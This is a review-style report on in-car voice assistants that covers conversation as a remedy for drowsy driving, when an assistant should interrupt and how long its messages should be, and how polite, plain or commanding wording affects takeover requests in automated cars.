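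According to a meta-analysis cited in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, purely auditory tasks made little difference to how quickly drivers responded to planned takeover requests. Because mental load does not always slow people down, designers need to measure drivers' responses to hazards directly.

Bond and colleagues staged hazards, including a dog and a child in the road, abrupt cut-ins and a sudden stop ahead, but they report no braking times, near misses or collisions. Their acceleration figures are ambiguous, because smoother speed could mean that drivers anticipated trouble and braked gently, or that they braked too little when the child stepped out.

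The figures also don't separate the time drivers spent talking from the time they were silent. Drivers spoke about ten times each, counting replies to the scripted lines, and a few chose not to talk to CARA, so most of each drive was probably quiet. Bond and colleagues suggest that drivers saved conversation for easy moments. That would explain why talking did little harm, but not why the whole drive became steadier. A detection response task would have helped explain the change. More missed signals would have suggested greater mental load, and fewer would have suggested restored attention.

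### Keeping sleepy drivers awake

Steadier lane keeping is more encouraging in a sleepy driver. Markkula and Engström (2017), in *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, point out that drowsiness and cognitive load have opposite effects on lane keeping. Drowsy drivers wander, so less wandering suggests that they have recovered some alertness.

*Effects of Adopting Voice Assistants Countermeasures on Alerting Drowsy Drivers Across Age* (Zhang, Carsten and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving simulator study of 29 men, 15 aged 24 to 35 and 14 aged 36 to 60. Each man came on five evenings, a week apart, after 16 hours awake. Between 9 pm and 1 am, in a dark room, he followed a truck travelling at a constant 90 km/h. The researchers waited until he rated his sleepiness at 7 or more on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and scored no more than 70% on a vigilance test, in which he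 pressed a button when a red square turned into a triangle.

The next three and a half minutes or so differed each week. The man heard nothing, listened to a French poem he could not understand, listened to familiar Chinese poems, repeated Chinese poems line by line, or heard one line and supplied the next. He believed he was using a real voice assistant, but an experimenter was playing recordings.

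In the last task, the men completed poems they had known since primary school, which is quite different from conversation. The European Transport Safety Council's summary, *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025), incorrectly describes this task as answering questions.

| Task | Sleepiness afterwards (younger men) | Wandering in the lane | Skin conductance (1 = start of drive) |
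|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Listening to French | 7.6 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Listening to Chinese | 7.1 | 1.02 | 1.64 |
| Repeating lines | 6.1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Supplying the next line | 4.8 | 0.83 | 1.99 |

Skin conductance rises with sweating and is a common measure of arousal. Speaking had a clearly larger effect than listening. It is less clear whether harder thinking also helped. Zhang and colleagues take the results as support for that idea, but the differences between repeating a line and supplying the next one were not statistically significant.

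The men also rated their overall workload lower when repeating lines than when they heard nothing (37.3 against 44.8). This fits the underload explanation, since struggling to stay awake is hard work. But a task can be too demanding to help. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer in which fatigued drivers recalled a close call and how it had affected them. Doing so did not relieve their fatigue or restore their performance.

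The two age groups did not differ on average in their responses to the five conditions, but the physical response varied more among the middle-aged men. Some of them may react strongly to a task that barely rouses another driver. The study included no women and nobody over 60.

The men's vigilance test results were less favourable than their own ratings. Among the younger men, accuracy afterwards did not differ significantly between the five conditions. The middle-aged men averaged 65% after supplying lines, compared with 43% after hearing nothing, but 65% is still below the 70% mark the researchers had used to identify drowsiness. After the same task, these men rated their sleepiness at 5.8, well below the cut-off of 7. A driver may therefore feel fit to continue before his reactions have recovered.

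Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit only during the task and immediately afterwards, so we don't know how long it lasts. They cite a study in which self-chosen music helped for 12 to 25 minutes, but that result may not carry over to speech. Nothing unexpected happened on their simulated road, so they did not test whether a man reciting poetry would brake in time.

### From hidden operators to a live language model

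In 2008 Leila Takayama and Clifford Nass found that drowsy drivers drove more safely and were happier when they repeated phrases than when they only listened. Bond and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Paul Atchley and colleagues gave drivers a verbal task only in the last part of an 80- to 90-minute drive, and the drivers' lane keeping improved.

Large, Burnett and Antrobus (2018), in *Driven to discussion*, tested something closer to real conversation. Twenty people made two half-hour simulator drives in the early afternoon, when alertness naturally dips, following a car at a steady 68 miles per hour. On one drive they talked to "Vid", a digital assistant operated by a hidden person, and their ratings suggested that they needed less effort to stay awake on that drive. Mahajan and Large later tested a voice assistant in a simulated automated car and found that even people who spoke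 little became more alert by listening, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that listening did little for alertness. The results may differ because Zhang's drivers were very sleepy and the poems they heard had nothing to do with the road.

*Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of a live language model in a real Level 3 car. Forty people rode in a converted Renault Zoe on a closed rural track in Australia, with a safety driver beside them. They watched videos for about half an hour and then sat through repetitive laps with nothing to do. Near the end, an assistant running on an OpenAI model talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The assistant did not speak to the other 15.

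Average sleepiness fell from 4.5 to 3.4 on the nine-point scale among drivers who talked, and rose from 4.1 to 4.7 among those who did not. Nearly all the drivers said the assistant was useful for waking them up. But a rating of 4.5 is around the middle of the scale, so these people were closer to bored than to falling asleep. The study also didn't test any other kind of interruption, so a chime might have worked as well as conversation.

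The drive ended with a takeover request, but Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how people responded to it. That would have been the most useful result for a Level 3 car, where little else needs the driver's attention during a conversation until they have to take control. They also did not determine how long the benefit lasts.

Some people found the assistant distracting or expected it to be, especially those who had not become sleepy. One pointed out that the question "what do you see around you?" might lead drivers to take their eyes off the road. Others found the talk dull or wanted to be able to switch it off.

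### Offering conversation against fatigue

The evidence supports offering short conversations only to drivers who are losing alertness on a quiet, monotonous road, since an alert driver gets the distraction without the benefit. The driver should have to speak, because listening alone has given mixed results. The topic should also be easy to drop, so a word game is better than an account of a past accident. Questions about the surroundings suit a Level 3 car better than one the person is driving, where looking for wildlife, for example, could distract them from the traffic.

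The conversation also has to stop when the driving becomes demanding. Bond and colleagues cite research in which passengers paused or changed the subject at such moments, and drivers made fewer errors when talking with them than when talking on a hands-free phone. An assistant without information about the road cannot do this reliably, so the driver needs an easy way to silence it. Such an assistant also should not tell a driver whether to overtake, even if the conversation has made them more alert.

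Conversation does not replace a break. Markkula and Engström define drowsiness as a loss of alertness governed by the body clock and the need for sleep. Conversation may raise arousal for a while, but it doesn't change the time of day or how long the driver has been awake. Stopping removes the immediate danger of falling asleep at the wheel and gives the driver a chance to nap.

A pleasant assistant could make matters worse by helping drowsy drivers feel able to continue. Zhang and colleagues note that many drivers already keep driving when they know they are drowsy. If a driver is struggling to stay awake, the assistant should recommend stopping, direct them to the nearest safe place, and keep talking only until they get there.

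## Choosing when to speak to a driver and how much to say

Suppose the navigation software detects a crash a few kilometres ahead. The assistant could announce it at once, wait for an easier stretch of road, or change the route silently. If it speaks, it could mention only the crash, add the reason for its advice, or report each step as it looks for another road. Timing and length are separate decisions, because a well-timed message can still be too long.

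The main studies of when to speak to a driver and how much to say used scripted voices or conversations between two people. Unlike a scripted message, a language model's answer can be any length, so the developer has to set a limit.

### Moments when drivers can listen

In *Is Now A Good Time?* (Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues, 2019), 63 people drove a Toyota Prius for about 50 minutes on motorway, suburban and city roads. Every 30 to 120 seconds a voice asked "Is now a good time?", and the driver answered yes or no, imagining that the car had something useful but not urgent to tell them. The researchers analysed 2,734 answers.

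Drivers preferred to listen when driving straight at a constant speed or standing still. They particularly disliked being spoken to during a manoeuvre or after leaving the planned route. A car can detect all these situations from its own speed, steering and navigation data. Other bad times to speak, such as when a cyclist is alongside or a car is backing out, are harder to detect because the system has to interpret the scene outside.

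The answers show when drivers felt able to listen, which may not be when they could listen safely. In the Gemini Live study, people rated a phone call as undemanding even though they missed many more signals during it. In *Learning When Agents Can Talk to Drivers Using the INAGT Dataset*, Wu, Ju and colleagues added outside observers' safety ratings to the same recordings to explore whether drivers were overconfident. Speaking to a driver who has stopped can also be risky, because distraction can linger after a voice task. A message that ends just as the light turns green may still affect the driver at the junction.

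One solution is for the assistant to ask whether the driver is free before giving a message. Semmens and colleagues cite research by McFarlane, who found that people coped best with interruptions when they could negotiate them or when a system took their workload into account. But asking also takes up the driver's attention, and "Do you have a moment?" is nearly as long as many of the messages it would introduce.

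In a car that drives itself, the person's own activity matters more. Wang, Gupta and Martelaro (2025), in *Non-Emergency Notification Timing in Autonomous Vehicles*, had people in a simulator rate moments as good or bad for an interruption. No single timing rule would suit all of them, because some were always available, some put their own activity first, some decided based on what they were reading or watching, and some based on their state of mind.

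### Speaking at once, later or not at all

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested whether a car should announce everything it notices. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as front-seat passengers in a simulated Level 4 car. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks, and watched a video.

On one set of rides, a recorded voice announced each event immediately. On the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a plan the researchers had drawn up in advance based on the event's importance and the passenger's activity. Passengers rated each event on seven-point scales. In the table, the first number in each pair is for immediate announcements and the second for the adaptive plan.

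| Event | Passenger's activity | Adaptive plan | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | At once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
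| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Overall, the adaptive plan cut the interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14 and raised appropriateness from 4.50 to 5.09, but usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71. That fall came entirely from the events where the assistant stayed silent. Delayed messages interrupted less and seemed more appropriate, and they were not significantly less useful. Delaying a message is therefore better than dropping it if the information will still be useful later.

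Passengers did not find silence about the pedestrian more appropriate than an announcement, even though they could see the pedestrian themselves. Some wanted to know that the car had detected the pedestrian too, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Hamid and colleagues suggest separating a short acknowledgment from the explanation, so that the car can immediately confirm that it has detected an important event and give the details later.

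After each set of rides, passengers also rated their overall trust. The average was 4.66 with immediate announcements and 5.08 with the adaptive plan, but the difference was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 points lower with the adaptive plan to 1.05 points higher, so the study does not rule out a worthwhile gain in trust. People who already trusted automated cars preferred the adaptive plan much more than people who did not (prior trust had a correlation of 0.79 with the difference in appropriateness), so a quiet car may suit experienced passengers but worry nervous ones.

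The emergency vehicle is a useful check on the ratings because passengers heard the same recording at the same moment on both sets of rides. They still found it slightly more interrupting under the adaptive plan, perhaps because a voice that is usually quiet is more startling when it speaks. The reductions in interruption for other events were much larger than this difference, so they are probably real. However, the researchers tried only one alternative for each event, so we can't tell whether a delayed message about the roadworks would have done better than silence.

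These results apply best to robotaxis and to Level 3 cars while the car is driving itself. A badly timed message annoys a passenger but can endanger a driver. Staying silent can also endanger a driver, who may need the information to act.

### Reporting progress on a long task

Assistants increasingly handle requests with several steps, such as finding an address in an email, checking the battery and planning a charging stop. Such a request can take most of a minute. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to fill the wait.

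Forty-five people from a car company sat in a stationary mock-up of a car and read requests aloud to a voice assistant. One task took 26 seconds and three steps, and the other took 45 seconds and six steps. One version of the assistant confirmed the request with a click and an on-screen message, then stayed silent until it gave a full answer, which started at 18 seconds in the shorter task and 33 seconds in the longer one. Every five seconds, the other version reported a planned step or a result, such as finding the right person in the contacts, and it ended with a shorter summary. The researchers scripted the replies but based their timing on a working language-model assistant.

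The running account made the assistant seem much faster, although both versions finished at the same time. People rated its speed about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a large effect (1.01 standard deviations). They rated the 45-second task with updates as faster than the 26-second task without them (4.97 against 4.10). Trust rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect (0.38). Task load fell by about 4 points out of 100, also a small effect (0.26), although the researchers had expected more messages to increase it. Most of the reduction was in frustration, while mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly.

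None of this shows that a running account is safe for a driver. In half of the tasks, people had to stop a simulated car from drifting sideways, using a mouse because the steering wheel did not work. Kirmayr and colleagues report only ratings, not how well people kept the car in its lane. People did not report significantly more load when steering than when parked, which suggests that the steering was fairly easy. In real traffic, any of the six updates could come at a bad moment.

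If the assistant picks the wrong Mr Bergheim from the contacts, updates let the driver correct it after a few seconds instead of hearing about the mistake at the end. The ratings don't capture this practical advantage, and a filler, such as a sound or the phrase "working on it", would not provide it. Kirmayr and colleagues did not test fillers, though they cite earlier work in which fillers made waits seem shorter.

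In interviews afterwards, people wanted the assistant to say less as it proved reliable and to remember their earlier choices. They still wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, and to check before contacting someone or sending an email, because a mistake there could be serious. They did not think choosing a McDonald's needed discussion. They disagreed about whether it should give updates while they were listening to music or talking with passengers, but many wanted a simple way to mute the voice.

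These were predictions about long-term use from people who had spent an hour with a prototype. Having the assistant say less as trust grows is also risky, because drivers may come to trust it faster than it deserves. Kirmayr and colleagues propose basing the reduction on the assistant's record of success instead, estimated from how often the driver accepts, corrects or overrides it. But a driver who has stopped checking will make few corrections, so the record will look better than it is. Designers should count confirmed successes, such as arriving at the intended address, and not treat a lack of complaints as proof of success.

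### Giving the reason

A reason can help a driver understand a request, but it takes time to hear and can make a mistaken system sound convincing. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) reports a study of this trade-off in a simulated Level 3 car. Thirty people, average age about 25, each made two drives with a small humanoid robot as the car's scripted voice. On the first drive, the robot said what was happening or what to do and then explained why. On the second, it left out the explanation and waited, and the driver could say "more information" up to twice for each event.

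For half of the people, everything the robot said was true. For the other half, one in three pieces of information about an event was false.

When the robot always gave reasons, drivers complied with takeover requests about equally often whether it was accurate or not. When it gave reasons only if asked, drivers with the inaccurate robot complied less often than those with the accurate one. Taylor and colleagues conclude that unrequested explanations can hide a system's unreliability and lead people to trust it too much.

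This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Drivers refused only nine of about 240 takeover requests across the experiment, so a few decisions account for the result. Everyone also heard the full explanations on the first drive, so by the second they had had more time to notice the robot's mistakes. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the accurate and inaccurate robots or between the two styles.

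Lower compliance is not necessarily safer either. The car asked the driver to take over when it had reached its limits, for example in fog or at roadworks. A driver who had learned to doubt the robot's facts might reasonably doubt the request too, but refusing would be the wrong choice if the car could not handle the conditions.

Accuracy had a clearer effect on how quickly drivers took over. They took 1.54 seconds on average with the accurate robot and 2.45 seconds with the inaccurate one, probably because they paused to check what it had told them. Giving reasons made no significant difference to these times, but they were measured from the moment the robot finished saying "please take over", so they exclude the time it spent on any earlier words. When the inaccurate robot gave reasons, drivers also reached a higher top speed after taking over (about 90 km/h, against 85 when it gave none).

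Eighteen of the 30 people preferred to hear the reason without asking, and the other 12 preferred the shorter message. People felt that the shorter style responded faster but took more effort because they had to work out the reason themselves. Nine people never asked for more information, and some pointed out that asking could be dangerous when there was little time. Designers therefore cannot count on drivers to request an explanation they need for safety. The message has to include it from the start unless the situation is obvious without it.

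### Handing over control in conversation

A planned handover leaves time for a short conversation. Clark, Large and colleagues (2023) analysed 120 handovers between human drivers to find out what people naturally say, in *Identifying interaction types and functionality for automated vehicle virtual assistants*. Each of the twenty pairs sat in a simulator with two sets of controls and a curtain between them. One person drove, playing the part of the automated car, while the other read. At a signal, the driver had to hand over control using speech alone. All the pairs had already practised with checklists and other set formats, but in these handovers they could talk as they liked.

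The researchers sorted the remarks into categories such as questions, facts and advice, and a statistical grouping produced four styles for the person playing the car:

- The Information Desk (39% of handovers) described the road and traffic.
- The Supervisor (33%) told the driver what to do and when to take control.
- The Interrogator (18%) quizzed the driver about the surroundings.
- The Converser (11%) mixed all of these without a clear aim.

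The people taking over also fell into four groups. Coordinators (35%) acknowledged what they heard and said when they were ready. Perceivers (27%) described what they could see, Inquirers (24%) asked questions, and Silent Receivers (14%) said little except that they were ready.

Half of the handovers took no more than 13.5 seconds and four turns, where a turn is one person's contribution before the other speaks. A quarter took more than 22 seconds, and the longest took 72. Handovers averaged 4.59 seconds per turn, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 127 metres. Handovers with more turns tended to take longer (correlation 0.84). The Information Desk style was the slowest, with a median of 19 seconds.

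Clark and colleagues recommend designing handovers with four to six turns in 14 to 22 seconds, ending with a clear instruction to take control. The range is a sensible starting point for a routine handover, but it is based on what people did when nobody was hurrying them. The analysis did not compare how well they drove afterwards, so it is not evidence that six turns prepare a driver better than two. A machine's response delay may also make each turn longer.

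Clark and colleagues suggest matching the assistant's style to the driver's, such as pairing an Information Desk assistant with an Inquirer driver. The human pairs matched styles only to a limited extent. Urgency seems a better basis for choosing a style, and Clark and colleagues also suggest the brisker Supervisor style when fog has disabled the sensors.

A driver who agrees to take over may still not be ready. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may only be cooperating. The Interrogator's method is a better check because only a driver who has looked can answer a question such as "Which lane is closed?" At the average pace of the human pairs, the question and answer would add about nine seconds,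 or 255 metres at 100 km/h. There is time for this in a planned handover but not in an emergency.

### Rules for interrupting

Hamid and colleagues recommend considering four things before speaking: how much the event matters, what the person is doing, whether the message will still be useful later, and whether the person needs confirmation that the car has noticed. For someone at the wheel, the demands of the road matter as well. A designer could combine these into the following rules:

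1. If the driver must act within seconds, speak at once and begin with the action.
2. If the driver must act later, calculate the last moment at which the message would still leave enough time. Wait for a steady stretch or a stop before then. If neither comes, give the shortest version by that deadline.
3. If the driver doesn't need to act but would want to know, hold the message for a quiet moment. Check that it is still true before giving it.
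4. If the driver can already see the event and there is nothing to add, stay silent, except for brief confirmations that the driver has chosen to receive.

A mute command should stop everything except safety warnings and takeover requests.

Earlier systems already did parts of this. Semmens and colleagues describe some that blocked certain phone and entertainment functions while the car was moving and queued warnings so that they did not overlap. Those systems had little information about the road or the driver. Better sensors make the second and third rules more practical, at least for assistants with access to the car's data.

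### One rerouting message at three lengths

Suppose a driver travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway needs to take the next exit because of a crash. The assistant speaks 150 words per minute, or 2.5 per second. The car travels 27.8 metres per second, so it covers about 11 metres for every word.

| Version | Message | Words | Speaking time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The route changes on the map | 0 | 0 s | 0 m |
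| Brief | "Crash ahead. Leave at the next exit." | 7 | 2.8 s | 78 m |
| Explanatory | "A crash five kilometres ahead has closed two lanes, and traffic is queuing for twenty minutes. Leave at the next exit and follow the old road to save twelve minutes." | 30 | 12 s | 333 m |

If the message starts 500 metres before the exit, the brief version leaves 422 metres, or about 15 seconds, to check the mirrors and change lanes. The explanatory version leaves 167 metres, or six seconds. It also makes the driver listen to 16 words of background before the instruction. Starting with "Leave at the next exit" would deliver the instruction in two seconds, and the reason could follow once the car was in the exit lane. A faster voice would also save time, but it might sound more urgent.

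Changing the route silently saves the driver no effort if they have to look at the map to notice the change, and they may miss the exit. Silence makes more sense in a fully automated car, where the passenger could hear about a new arrival time later.

Five kilometres before the exit, the driver has three minutes, so the assistant can wait for a steady stretch and give the brief message with an offer of more detail. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) offers a rough limit for such messages. Its scoring rule gives full marks for brevity to messages of eight words or fewer and none to those over 15. The brief version would get full marks and the explanatory version none. The rule draws on earlier research that favours short warnings, but a word count doesn't show whether a message left out something the driver needed.

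The assistant must also decide whether to ask permission. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of initiative: the assistant can give no help, help the driver do the task, act only after approval, act unless the driver objects, or act alone. In the study, 19 people repeated a rerouting scenario in virtual reality while software adjusted the level of initiative, the volume and the visual signals according to their ratings. They found the assistant less demanding and more useful over successive rounds, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

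Susak and colleagues also cite a road study in which drivers accepted 95% of rerouting offers from a simulated assistant. With acceptance that high, the assistant could announce a new route and switch to it unless the driver objects, rather than asking each time. A driver who is merging or braking may not have time to object, so the change should be easy to reverse, and the assistant should not treat silence as consent to anything with more serious consequences, such as a toll or a message to someone else.

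## Choosing the wording: polite, plain or commanding

An assistant can ask a driver to take control by saying "Take over now" or "Could you take over, please?" The choice of wording may affect how quickly the driver responds, whether they resent the request, and whether they think it is optional. Most experiments on this choice used scripted voices, some used written messages, and very few used language models.

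### Politeness theory

*Politeness*, a 1987 book by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, sets out the standard account of why people soften requests. It starts from "face", the self-image a person wants others to respect. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish for approval. A request threatens negative face because it limits what the hearer can do, while a criticism threatens positive face.

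Brown and Levinson estimate the seriousness of a threat by adding up three things:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes on the hearer in their culture. The larger W is, the more the speaker softens the request. These quantities have no units, so the formula only ranks situations. For example, asking a stranger for a lift home ranks higher than asking a colleague for a pen.

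Positive politeness softens a request by appealing to friendliness or a shared purpose, as in "Let's get you ready to drive." Dispatchers do something similar when they tell a caller "we are going to do CPR." Negative politeness acknowledges that the request imposes on the listener and seems to let them refuse, as in "Sorry to interrupt, but could you take over?" *Proposal of Driving Support Agent Which Speak Based on Politeness Theory* describes an assistant that chose between such strategies. One strategy made people feel more familiar with the assistant, and the other gave the impression of careful support.

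According to Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, people do not soften a request when time is short. Someone who sees a fire shouts "Get out!", and a more polite sentence would make the fire seem less urgent. Softening is also unnecessary when the request obviously benefits the hearer, as in "Mind the step." Both conditions hold when a driver must take over from the car in an emergency, so the theory favours a bare instruction. It favours more politeness for a suggestion that the driver is free to reject, such as stopping for coffee. But the theory describes how people speak to each other, and it is not obvious how much social distance or difference in power there is between a driver and a car.

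### One takeover request in four forms

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway enters fog too thick for its sensors. The times below are based on a speaking rate of 150 words per minute.

| Form | Request | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding | "Take over immediately!" | 3 | 1.2 s |
| Plain | "You need to take over." | 5 | 2.0 s |
| Polite | "Could you take over the driving, please?" | 7 | 2.8 s |
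| Reason-giving | "You need to take over because fog has blocked the sensors." | 11 | 4.4 s |

The polite form takes 1.6 seconds longer than the commanding one, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 44 metres in that time. It is also a question, so a driver absorbed in a film could think taking over is optional. "Please take over" is courteous but still clearly an instruction. Giving the reason is useful here because the driver then knows to expect poor visibility, but it can come after the instruction.

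### Politeness in normal driving and after a failure

Lee, Lee and Ryu (2019), in *Vehicle Politeness in Driving Situations*, tested whether politeness works equally well during normal events and when the automation fails. Their automated car spoke either plainly or politely in each situation, which gives four combinations. The reported statistics correspond to about 56 people, and the rating scale had at least nine points, since one average was 8.64. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

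| Rating | Normal events, plain / polite | Failures, plain / polite |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 6.96 / 7.90* | 7.70 / 7.15 |
| Intention to use | 7.46 / 8.27* | 7.86 / 7.87 |
| Social presence (sense of driving with a companion) | 6.96 / 8.06* | 7.37 / 7.65 |
| Ease of understanding | 7.93 / 7.66 | 8.16 / 7.43* |
| Openness to the instructions | 6.50 / 6.90 | 7.32 / 6.08* |

Politeness made normal driving more satisfying and made people more willing to use the car. When the automation failed, polite instructions were harder to understand and lowered openness by 1.24 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1).

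People scored high on "openness" if the instructions did not make them feel forced, burdened or obliged; the score did not measure compliance. So polite wording during failures made people feel more pressured, when it is meant to do the opposite. This may be because a courteous request feels like pressure when refusing is impossible, or because the extra words were a burden at a bad moment.

The openness result is only suggestive. Lee and colleagues ran 21 significance tests, of which about one would be expected to come out significant by chance, and answers to the three questions behind the openness score were only moderately consistent. People also rated the car as a whole, after experiencing both normal events and failures, so the scores of 7.32 and 6.08 compare overall ratings of cars that had spoken plainly or politely during failures, not how people felt when the failures happened.

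*Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers’ trust in autonomous vehicles* (Lee and Lee, 2022) examined three forms of politeness: asking for help, giving a reason and expressing gratitude. In two experiments, drivers judged polite cars more sociable and trustworthy and found their instructions more acceptable. The paper recommends giving reasons and thanking the driver. Thanks are easy to add because they come after the driver has acted and don't delay the takeover.

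Lee and Lee also propose that drivers trust a polite car more because they notice its politeness immediately, which strengthens their sense that the car is a social presence. In this explanation, the extra trust doesn't depend on how well the car drives.

### Commanding and informal prompts

A study from the University of Nottingham seems to favour a firmer style. In *Effects of Wording and Gendered Voices on Acceptability of Voice Assistants*, Jestin, Fischer and colleagues (2022) showed driving videos to 18 people over a video call and played scripted prompts for handing control to the driver or back to the car. The prompts had commanding, formal and informal versions. People did not perceive the commanding and formal versions as significantly different, so the researchers merged them.

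On five-point scales, people rated the merged group more appropriate than the informal prompts (3.91 against 3.29), more effective (3.94 against 3.41) and better at raising alertness (3.75 against 3.28). They rated the informal prompts friendlier (3.78 against 2.81) and more entertaining, but also more annoying. Wording made no significant difference to how trustworthy, helpful or distracting a prompt seemed.

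This doesn't contradict the experiments on politeness, because the researchers compared different things. One "formal" prompt gave fog as the reason, followed by "Please take over the car now." An informal one began with "Hey" and included "I think I could take over if you'd like." The informal prompt is arguably more polite in Brown and Levinson's sense, since it leaves the driver a choice. People may have disliked its chattiness and uncertainty rather than its courtesy.

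Nobody in the study drove, so it shows which prompts people approve of, not which ones work. Jestin and colleagues cite an experiment by Wong and colleagues in which a more assertive voice made people in a self-driving car react faster, even when they were absorbed in another task. Wong's team changed the wording and the tone together, so the wording alone may not explain the faster reactions.

### Informative and conversational styles

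Outside emergencies, an assistant can report events tersely or describe them as a companion would. *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance*, a Virginia Tech study, compared the two styles. Twenty-four people aged 19 to 33 each made four seven-minute drives in a simulated Level 3 car, hearing either a voice alone or a small humanoid robot. The informative style used lines such as "Red light ahead", which became "We are waiting for the signal to turn green" in the conversational style.

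Seventeen people ranked a conversational version first, and 11 of them chose the one without the robot. Seven people said they disliked the informative versions because they were impolite, commanding or robotic. However, questionnaire ratings of trust and likeability did not differ significantly between the styles.

Both styles used the same takeover requests, which began with "Take over immediately" and then named the problem, such as fog. As one would expect, drivers took over about equally fast, in 1.46 seconds with the informative voice and 1.40 seconds with the conversational one.

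At roadworks, drivers kept a steadier lane position after hearing the conversational style than after the terse one, and without the robot they also drove more slowly. In the other takeovers, the conversational style led to lower peak sideways acceleration. The researchers suggest that the terse voice irritated drivers and that people drive faster when irritated, but they did not measure anger, so this is a guess.

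However, people did worse with the conversational style when the researchers paused the simulation and asked multiple-choice questions about what was around the car, what it meant and what would happen next. The researchers suspect that drivers relied on the friendly voice to tell them what mattered.

The wording could also explain the result. "Exit ahead" directs attention to the road in front, while "We are entering a new road" describes what the car is already doing. The conversational messages were also longer, averaging 1.97 seconds against 1.09, and some contained extra information. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effects of content and length.

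Drivers who were less aware of their surroundings did well here because the car warned them each time. They might do worse if the automation failed without warning. A designer could keep the friendly "we" and still draw attention to the road, for instance with "We have a red light ahead."

### Matching the driver's personality

The best wording may depend on the listener's personality. Psychologists describe people who tend to take charge and speak firmly as dominant, and those who are more hesitant and accommodating as submissive. People often respond better to others who resemble them, so firm wording might work best for dominant drivers and tentative wording for submissive ones.

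In a simulator study of 49 drivers, *Similarity may be safer* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that when the style of a spoken takeover request matched the driver's personality, drivers turned their attention back to the road sooner and drove more steadily afterwards. Drivers responded faster to an accident ahead than to roadworks, but they drove less steadily. Matching the style to their personality reduced that loss of steadiness.

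In *Driving with a Speech Interaction System*, Jonsson and Dahlbäck tested one blended voice on all drivers. Thirty students at Linköping University in Sweden, 18 dominant and 12 submissive, drove a simulated route of about 16 kilometres with a scripted navigation system. The system used dominant wording, such as "You should definitely turn right", rather than the submissive "Perhaps you should turn right". To offset this, they had the lines recorded in a lower, flatter and slower voice than a typical dominant one.

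With the blended voice, dominant drivers followed an average of 25.1 of the 30 instructions and submissive drivers followed 24.4. Both groups remembered about eight of ten facts the voice had mentioned and had similar numbers of accidents. But dominant drivers found the system more annoying (5.7 against 2.8 on a ten-point scale) and were more likely to turn it off (4.8 against 2.4).

Even the performance result is uncertain. Jonsson and Dahlbäck conclude that the blend works as well as a matched voice, but they tested no matched voice in this experiment and instead compared the results with those of an earlier experiment, which used different people in Britain. Submissive drivers also broke more traffic rules on average (11.1 times against 7.8). That difference was not significant, but a group of 30 is too small to rule out a real difference.

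The two studies tested different options, so they conflict less than they seem to. Ma's team compared matching with mismatching, while Jonsson and Dahlbäck tried a compromise. An experiment with all three would show which is best. Until someone runs it, the compromise is the more practical choice because it doesn't require classifying each driver. Jonsson and Dahlbäck needed a 60-item questionnaire to do that, and a carmaker that guessed instead would sometimes produce a mismatch.

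Tentative wording is a poor default. In the earlier British experiment, drivers of both types felt less at ease with the submissive voice than with the dominant one.

### Whether people do what a message asks

Approval of a request is weak evidence that people will obey it. The clearest measurement of compliance comes from written signs on another car. Li, He and Chen (2025), in *Express What I Think*, had 32 people drive in a simulator on a busy motorway while other cars tried to cut in ahead of them. The cars showed either no message or one of three:

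- a command, "Changing lanes, slow down immediately"
- a polite request, "Changing lanes, please yield to me"
- an explanation, "About to exit ramp, preparing for lane change"

All three messages (a polite request, a command and an explanation) made drivers yield more often than no message did. Drivers yielded about 35% more often to the polite request than to the command, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. With the polite request, the cars were also on average 1.8 seconds further from a collision at the riskiest moment than with the command. Drivers did not yield significantly more often to the polite request than to the explanation.

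These drivers were deciding whether to do a stranger a favour and could refuse, which is the situation where politeness theory predicts that softer wording will help most. A takeover request from a car that can't continue is different, because refusing is dangerous and complying is in the driver's own interest. The messages also requested slightly different actions, since a driver can yield without slowing down immediately.

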